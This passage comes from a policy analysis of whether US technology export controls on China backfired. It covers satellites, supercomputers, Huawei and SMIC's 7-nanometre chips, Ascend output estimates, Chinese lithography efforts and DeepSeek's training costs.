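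American manufacturers lost customers far beyond China, because a single American part could put a whole satellite under the State Department's rules. According to industry figures, the US share of world satellite-making revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to a little over 40% in the years after the change. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because American factories had been building large fleets such as Iridium's, and such orders dried up in the telecoms slump after 2000. The share has since recovered to about 50%, but The Foreign Service Journal (2025) attributes the recovery to other commercial space policies. From 2014 the United States eased the rules for most countries, but not for China.

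The poor state of official cooperation in space is hard to attribute to the satellite controls. A separate 2011 law barred NASA from most joint work with China, and the two governments still opened a dialogue on civil space in 2015.

### Supercomputers and the TOP500

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI chips. They use similar hardware, and the same office, BIS, controlled their export. In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ran on Intel chips, and its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to roughly double its peak speed by adding more of them.

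On 18 February 2015 BIS put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American technology. BIS believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons work. It refused Intel's application for a licence to supply the upgrade.

Sixteen months later, in June 2016, a new Chinese machine built with Chinese processors, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. Its measured speed was 93 petaflops, or 93 thousand trillion calculations per second, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2. The refusal may have backfired by adding money and urgency to the programme, but it did not start it. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a machine with 40,960 of them, and another Sunway computer had been running on an earlier Chinese processor since 2011.

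TaihuLight was also weaker than its rank suggested. The TOP500 uses a test that rewards fast processors even if their memory is slow. On HPCG, a test that depends more on memory, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops and the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2 reached 0.58.

Tianhe-2's upgrade gives a better idea of the delay. In July 2015 its builders announced a Chinese replacement for the Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, and hoped to install it in 2016. The upgraded machine did not appear in the ranking until June 2018, and it still used Intel's main processors. The university's other projects may have suffered less. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the university got round the ban to obtain Intel Xeon chips for advanced supercomputers, and quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who called the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies.

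BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon and four other organisations in June 2019. In April 2021 it added seven more, including TaihuLight's host centre and the designers of its processor. During these years China stopped entering its fastest machines in the TOP500. Researchers believe that two Chinese computers had passed 1,000 petaflops by 2021, but neither appeared in that year's rankings. The total number of Chinese entries fell from 226 in June 2020 to 80 in June 2024.

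The Chinese centres gave no official reason. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's organisers, has suggested that they fear provoking further American restrictions. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that China had decided not to inflame the rivalry by showing off its newest machine. By that summer Washington had also cut off the telecoms company Huawei, so the supercomputer rules may not have been the only cause, or even the main one.

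Chinese scientists still published some details. In 2021 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's best-known award, for simulating a quantum circuit on one of the unranked machines. Their paper described the processor and the speed they reached. This fits Dongarra's explanation, since they were apparently willing to inform specialists but not to claim a public first place that politicians in Washington would notice. Even this partial secrecy deprived outsiders of a regular, comparable measure of Chinese computing.

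### How far the precedents reach

| What the US withheld | Substitute | Time taken | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers such as IBM's System/360 | Ryad, on public display in May 1973 | 8 to 9 years after IBM's launch | Poor storage devices, software and repairs |
| Satellites and their parts, from March 1999 | First Chinese communications satellite for a foreign customer, May 2007 | 8 years | Lost power after 18 months |
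| Intel chips for Tianhe-2, from February 2015 | Chinese accelerators in the June 2018 ranking | A little over 3 years | Still needed Intel's main processors |

These cases show that the first substitute tends to have serious faults, and that a rival can top a ranking while it still trails in ordinary use. The times above don't measure how long the controls delayed each target, because the target might have wanted its own product anyway.

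Three cases are too few to estimate how often technology denial works, and people usually choose cases because they already know the outcome. Opponents of controls can cite TaihuLight, but supporters can cite jet engines, which China was still buying from Russia for its fighters more than 25 years after Western countries stopped selling it arms in 1989.

There is even less evidence on whether denial makes targets more hostile. The Soviet Union was already an enemy when CoCom began, and there were no government talks on supercomputing that the 2015 refusal could have damaged. Only the TOP500 withdrawal shows a target becoming more secretive soon after new controls. The owners of the machines involved had previously been happy to publicize them.

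The 2015 restrictions also covered less of the supply chain. The United States withheld finished chips, but Chinese designers could still use American design software and foreign factories. TSMC in Taiwan made processors for Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to Tianhe-2's builders, until BIS listed Phytium in 2021. The controls since 2022 cover the factories and their tools as well as the chips, so developing substitutes will probably take China longer than the three years it took with Tianhe-2.

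## Huawei, SMIC and the 7-nanometre chip

The United States cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories in 2020, two years before it restricted chip sales to China as a whole. Critics of export controls often cite Huawei as a case in which the controls backfired, leaving the target stronger or more hostile than it would otherwise have been. By 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory, and it now supplies AI chips to Chinese companies that once bought from Nvidia.

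### Before and after the cut-off

Huawei makes network equipment and phones, and designs its own chips, including Kirin processors for phones and Ascend processors for AI. Before the sanctions, TSMC manufactured Huawei's best designs. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a recent Kirin chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first process to use EUV light and, with Apple, one of the first customers for its 5-nanometre process.

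Huawei's AI hardware was also competitive. The Ascend 910, launched in August 2019, could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for Nvidia's best data-centre chip of the time, the V100. Huawei had no obvious disadvantage in raw speed, but it was not really ahead because Nvidia had far better software.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 over alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips. In May 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. TSMC depended on such tools and stopped deliveries to Huawei in September. Huawei later bought phone processors from the American company Qualcomm, but only versions limited to 4G networks.

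Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, second only to Samsung. Market researchers put its shipments at about 190 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. Some of the fall came from losing its cheaper brand, Honor, which Huawei sold in November 2020 because of the sanctions. Revenue from its consumer business halved in 2021, from 483 billion to 243 billion yuan.

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without saying who had made its processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the chip using a 7-nanometre process called N+2. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre process from 2018.

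The chip was an advance for SMIC but a recovery for Huawei, whose previous Kirin chip, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, had used TSMC's newer 5-nanometre process. TechInsights reported in 2022 that a 7-nanometre bitcoin-mining chip made by SMIC had been shipping since about July 2021. The October 2022 rules therefore can't have prompted SMIC's move to 7 nanometres, although they failed to stop SMIC from improving on it.

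### Fine lines from older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines. In one exposure a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. Parts of SMIC's newest process, N+3, need lines about 32 nanometres apart. STEEL Team and colleagues worked out from microscope images how SMIC probably forms the narrow fins of silicon in its transistors:

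1. The DUV machine prints a row of temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches it off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of each ridge.
3. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls, so the walls are 64 nanometres apart.
4. It uses the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 and 3, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.
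5. It cuts away the lines that the circuit doesn't need and etches the rest into the silicon.

Engineers call one round of this "double patterning" and two rounds "quadruple patterning". SMIC also appears to need quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC's comparable 6-nanometre process, N6, needs only double patterning. The extra coating and etching take time and machinery and add chances for error. A film that is slightly too thick makes every line the wrong width, and a misplaced cut can break a wire.

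Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors. TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

Errors also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the probability that a chip of area A has none is e^(−A × D). If D were 0.2, 26% of pieces of silicon the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C (about 6.65 square centimetres) would work, compared with 45% of pieces the size of those in the newer Ascend 950 (4 square centimetres). The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the silicon for this reason.

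SMIC does not publish its yields. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. *American Affairs* describes yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as often low and inconsistent.

N+3 still fits slightly more transistors into each square millimetre than TSMC's N6, with 113 million compared with 108 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. But density doesn't guarantee performance. STEEL Team and colleagues found that Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's best core at ordinary calculations and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5.

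Huawei hopes to get round the limits of DUV by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its newest phone processor, released in October 2026, uses the method, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei says it will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but its density figure includes the transistors in every layer. Measured the same way, an AMD chip due in 2026 would be more than 50% denser than Huawei's 2031 target.

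### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Ascend production grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, but much of the silicon came from Taiwan. The Decoder reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC by getting around the controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and the Ascend 910C contains two, so the stockpile was enough to supply every Ascend chip from both years.

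For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed by IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, which would make only about 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI divides its estimate by the kind of memory that Huawei can get:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
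| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

SMIC makes the dies for the 950 series, so about 1.07 million of these chips would contain Chinese silicon. That figure is much better evidence of Chinese manufacturing than the totals for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies.

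High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tighter limit. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is expanding, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16% of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese HBM.

The chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But data may have to cross several shared connections to reach a distant chip, and Huawei has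 not published the figures needed to judge how well the system works.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028, down from 73, but to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7. Nvidia would then still produce about 100 times as much in total. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

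These figures compare Nvidia with Huawei, so they don't directly compare the United States with China. Nvidia sells worldwide, and China has other chip designers. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, so its chips partly replace Huawei's Ascends instead of adding to them.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% because of what it said was a component shortage. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running them.

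### Chinese lithography machines

To expand without foreign permission, Chinese factories also need Chinese machines. The closest to use is a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company plans to produce 12 by the end of the year. Reuters had earlier reported that a state-owned company, which had absorbed some of Yuliangsheng's staff, was aiming for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC is testing Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips and still relies on ASML for production. The machine reportedly uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

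The more ambitious project is to build an EUV machine. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, though the Chinese team can copy a design that already works.

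Engineers received identity cards in false names and had to call one another by those names at work. Huawei, which coordinates companies and institutes across the country for the project, kept its own teams isolated from one another. Some staff slept on site during the week and had limited access to their phones. One person told Reuters that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

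The secrecy fits the claim that controls make China hide its progress, but there are other explanations. The project relied on reverse-engineering ASML's machines and on components that suppliers could not legally export to it, which those involved would have had reason to hide even if relations with Washington were good. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions.

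Other Chinese companies have sought publicity. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Foreign governments therefore have to judge Chinese progress from a secret project that may be more advanced than it looks and public ones that may be less advanced than they look.

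### What the sanctions may have strengthened

The best argument that the sanctions backfired is that they gave Chinese chipmakers a customer they had lacked. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest buyers. When it could no longer order from TSMC, it had to take its designs, engineers and money to SMIC, and it had good reason to accept low yields that another customer would have refused. SMIC is now licensing its two latest 7-nanometre processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

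Huawei also began to organise the chip factories' suppliers. Its investment arm has put money into makers of lenses and light sources for lithography. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan as saying that Huawei has "a project management role" in the DUV effort, which requires thousands of suppliers and customers to coordinate. China had been trying to build lithography machines for years, but no company had been able to persuade factories to test them. American Affairs reports that other Chinese companies are wary of Huawei's dominance.

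State funding has also grown, with China's national chip investment fund raising about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It is hard to say how much of the increase the sanctions caused, because the industry was also growing and plans for the 2019 round predated Huawei's addition to the US Entity List.

The pressure on buyers is easier to link to American policy. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Chinese officials began urging companies to use domestic AI chips after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025. Huawei executive Eric Xu said that Chinese chips were less powerful than imports but that their supply was guaranteed. He added that people in China did not accept outsiders deciding which products they could have. Xu has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is the one Copeland's theory predicts, because the theory holds that dependent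 buyers care mainly about whether trade will last.

### What China would probably have done anyway

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before it lost access to TSMC. In June 2014 the government set a goal of matching the world's leaders in the main parts of chipmaking by 2030, and "Made in China 2025" followed in 2015. A state research project on EUV optics, led by an institute in Changchun that later worked on the Shenzhen prototype, finished in 2017. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales the following year. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before its listing.

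However, plans are weak evidence of what would have happened without sanctions. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, met about 10% of the country's chip demand in 2010 and only 16% in 2020. Chinese companies largely ignored the call for self-reliance while they could buy better chips abroad, which supports the idea that sanctions pushed them to act on the plans.

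SMIC's schedule is harder to reconcile with the claim that the controls backfired. In December 2020 its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote in a resignation letter published by Chinese media that his team had finished developing a 7-nanometre process and could start trial production the next April. Early work on 5- and 3-nanometre processes was waiting for an EUV machine. SMIC therefore had a 7-nanometre process almost ready within months of TSMC's last deliveries to Huawei, and it had expected to go further with foreign equipment.

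SMIC also seems to be falling further behind TSMC. The table compares when each company first produced chips of roughly similar density in volume:

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or 16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021–23 | 3 to 5 years |
| 6 nanometres | 2020 | 2025 | About 5 years |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | Perhaps 2028 | Up to 8 years |

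The last row is a forecast. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects an Ascend chip to use it in late 2028. A phone chip might use it sooner. If the forecast is right, SMIC's delay grows most at the process where TSMC began to rely heavily on EUV. This suggests that denying China EUV machines has mattered more than denying it finished chips.

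Huawei's AI hardware has lost even more ground. It was roughly level with Nvidia's in 2019 and is now about four years behind. Nvidia's success explains part of the gap, since it also pulled away from most American competitors. But Reuters' sources on the EUV project, who had no obvious reason to make US policy look good, said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

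The sanctions therefore seem to have weakened Huawei's AI chips while making China's factories more important and perhaps more capable. The weaker chips probably matter more for the race over the next few years, because Chinese developers can't train models on chips from factories that haven't been built yet. The factories could matter more in the 2030s.

### A faster programme or a captive market

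Ascend sales would rise if the sanctions had sped up Chinese technology, but also if Chinese buyers had lost their alternatives, so rising sales don't show how far the sanctions backfired. If the sanctions had sped up the technology, China would reach a given technical level earlier than it would have without them.

One way to judge the sanctions' effect is to compare results with plans from around the time of the cut-off. SMIC's first 7-nanometre process was roughly on schedule, since Liang expected trial production in April 2021 and the bitcoin-mining chip was shipping by about July. In 2020 Chinese media expected Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, to deliver a 28-nanometre DUV machine by the end of 2021. According to TrendForce, the machine was still in the last stage of customer testing in 2026. Companies often miss ambitious targets, so this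 delay doesn't prove that the sanctions slowed the work, but neither case suggests that they sped it up much.

A second test is whether buyers choose Chinese products when they have an alternative, which would show that the products are succeeding on merit. This isn't happening on a large scale, either among Chinese factories choosing machines for chips they could still make with ASML's or among foreign data centres choosing between Ascends and Nvidia chips. China still accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, and Huawei can't meet demand at home, let alone abroad. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Purchases made after the controls are loosened are a poor test, though, if officials are telling companies to buy Chinese.

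Yields and production times would be better measures of SMIC's technical progress than sales, because a government can raise output by paying for more factories, even if each remains inefficient. It would be a sign of progress if SMIC's yields improved faster than TSMC's did at the same stage, or if its production time fell from eight months towards three. SMIC and Huawei have commercial reasons to keep these figures private and, since the sanctions, political ones too.

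The test will be clearer once the HBM stockpile runs out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. If Huawei makes far more than that without large-scale smuggling, China's memory industry will have advanced faster than outside analysts thought possible, even though they already knew about the sanctions, the subsidies and Huawei's role.

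## DeepSeek and training with less compute

Huawei will need years to replace Nvidia's chips, so Chinese developers have good reason to train models with fewer chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a model called V3 and reported that its training had cost $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

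### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training cost, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
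| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on how to respond | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

With 2,048 chips, the main stage took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

DeepSeek stated that its total for the V3 run leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total is a rental price for one run, so it also doesn't show what the company spent on staff and hardware. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first American rule. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips (which include the H100, H800 and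 H20). The same estimate puts their spending on servers at $1.63 billion, about 290 times the cost of the V3 run.

R1 added little to the bill. In a *Nature* article in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

### Which savings answer the controls

The H800 performs AI calculations as fast as the H100. To satisfy the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A training technique is therefore a response to the controls only if slower links make it more useful.

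The largest saving comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design rather than from anything to do with links. Google researchers were using this design years before the controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In most layers, a small routing step picks 8 of 256 specialised blocks (the experts) for each token, and one further block handles every token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. If V3 had needed as many operations per token as Llama, and the chips had worked equally efficiently, the main stage of training would have cost about $52 million.

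DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 uses for attention. While a model writes, it stores some numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. V3 compresses these into a shorter list, which takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so each chip can serve more users. An H800 has as much memory as an H100, so American companies would gain just as much from this technique.

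The third technique is training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory, this doubles the speed of the multiplications and halves the memory they need, but it also adds rounding errors, and one extreme value can make the numbers scaled with it less precise. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups. It also regularly moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip, because Nvidia's Hopper chips kept them imprecisely, a design weakness that the export controls did not cause. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

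The controls matter more for communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips in different servers, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the calculations. Chips that waited for each transfer to finish before calculating would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that works on one batch of data while another is in transit. Managing this traffic takes up to 20 of the processor cores on each chip, which leaves fewer for calculations. Any company that spreads experts over many servers has communication delays, but slow links make them worse.

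DeepSeek's clearest response to the controls was to avoid splitting single large multiplications among several chips during training. Developers often split them, but the chips then have to exchange partial results constantly, and Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800's links were too slow for this. They also present DeepSeek's routing limit, which sends each token to at most four servers, as an adaptation to the H800. That limit is less clearly a response to the controls, because reducing traffic between servers would have helped with H100s too. The links inside DeepSeek's servers were four times as fast as those between servers, and with H100s the ratio would have been about nine.

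These choices are good evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since Nvidia could never legally sell them to China, but a company with plenty of H100s would have had less need to design around slow links.

The controls seem to have affected the size of DeepSeek's cluster more than the design of its model. The cluster's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

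### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers in China were finding ways to use limited computing power more efficiently. The legal scholar Angela Zhang called these gains a direct response to the restrictions. The idea reappears in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which describes Chinese laboratories as adapting to hardware limits rather than being held back by them, but accepts that the controls limit their computing power.

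Others used DeepSeek to argue that the controls help China's chipmakers. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from a Washington technology policy think tank, takes DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that China can succeed with affordable chips instead of the best ones. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so its success is weak evidence about Chinese hardware. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues more directly, as David Sacks later did, that a shortage of American chips encourages Huawei to invest more. That could be true even if the shortage did not affect how efficiently DeepSeek trained its models.

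Allen made three replies to the claim that scarcity had spurred innovation:

- Every leading AI company was already trying to save computing power, because it saves money. High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls began.
- The right comparison is with a China that could buy any chip it wanted. Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that this China would already be ahead of the United States.
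- Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it didn't sell to China went to someone else, usually in the United States.

The first reply is incomplete, since a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger incentive to save compute than one that can. The second is the right question, but Allen's answer is speculation. The third adds an effect that critics of the controls had mostly ignored, although the effect exists only while chips are scarce.

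In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's costs had fallen no faster than everyone else's. They should have fallen faster if scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually efficient. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 came close to American models that were roughly a year old, so it would normally have cost about a quarter as much. It was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so by his estimate a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much.

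Amodei would say only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. His trend implies that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. That threshold depends on his guess that costs fall fourfold each year. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods alone cut the computing power needed threefold each year. At that rate the threshold falls to about $33 million, and V3 may have been slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had called for stricter controls before R1 appeared, but even at the slower rate, V3's cost shows no sign of a dramatic jump.

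DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a later annotated translation of the interview, describes the company as fully funded by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money.

Amodei, by contrast, thought the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and that the company had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for its 2024 models but expected to run short afterwards. Allen likewise blames a flaw in the 2022 rule that let Nvidia keep selling nearly full-strength chips to China for another year.

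Either account is a problem for the claim that the controls backfired. If DeepSeek had plenty of chips, scarcity can't explain its efficiency. If it was short of chips, the controls were limiting what it could train. They backfired only if what DeepSeek learned from the shortage helped it more than the lack of chips held it back, which nobody has shown.

### Why efficiency also helps whoever has more chips

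DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters. Suppose an American developer has 10 units of computing power and a Chinese developer has 1. A method that doubles what each chip can do gives them the equivalent of 20 and 2 units, so the American developer still has ten times as much.

The effect of efficiency gains on the American lead depends on how performance grows with computing power. In Amodei's example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If an American developer has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one, doubling efficiency adds about 6 percentage points to both scores and leaves the gap at 20 points. Allen suggests that the American side could gain more, which is most plausible for serving customers. If the Chinese developer could serve one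 million users before the doubling and the American developer ten million, they could then serve two million and twenty million. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a time after R1's success. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it had run out of capacity.

Better hardware is still an advantage when the software is good. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the only limit. The maximum was 67 tokens per second on a network like DeepSeek's and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips. Real speeds would be lower on both.

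Efficiency gains do help a follower reach any fixed level of ability. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model in about 20 months without buying more chips. At that rate, the lag of 7 to 10 months that Amodei saw in V3 corresponds to a two- or threefold disadvantage in computing power. That is close to his estimate of the difference in chips, though the match may be a coincidence. Export controls can delay the point at which a Chinese model can help with a serious cyberattack, for example, but better methods will eventually bring that ability within reach of a smaller cluster.

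### Ascend chips and the V4 models

China's push for self-reliance in chips slowed DeepSeek's work on its next major model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends to run the model.

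In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The report relied on six unnamed sources, according to Rambler's *DeepSeek заподозрили в использовании запрещенных чипов Nvidia*. The sources also said that DeepSeek was finding it harder than expected to use its new design in larger models, and that part of the team hoped to finish by the Chinese New Year. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, in Flash and Pro versions.

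By then DeepSeek was looking for outside investors. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes in which Liang told them that differences in computing power explained every gap with the United States, including those in talent and models. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May and the leak to 23 July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Yicai published its article. Liang also had reason to blame a lack of resources because he was asking for money, though the message matches what he said in 2024, when he wasn't raising any. He attributed the gap in computing power to both the restrictions on buying chips and China's smaller investment in AI, so lifting the controls would remove only one of the causes he named.

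### Claims of distillation

American companies have another explanation for DeepSeek's low costs, which is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek used R1's outputs to improve V3's reasoning. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

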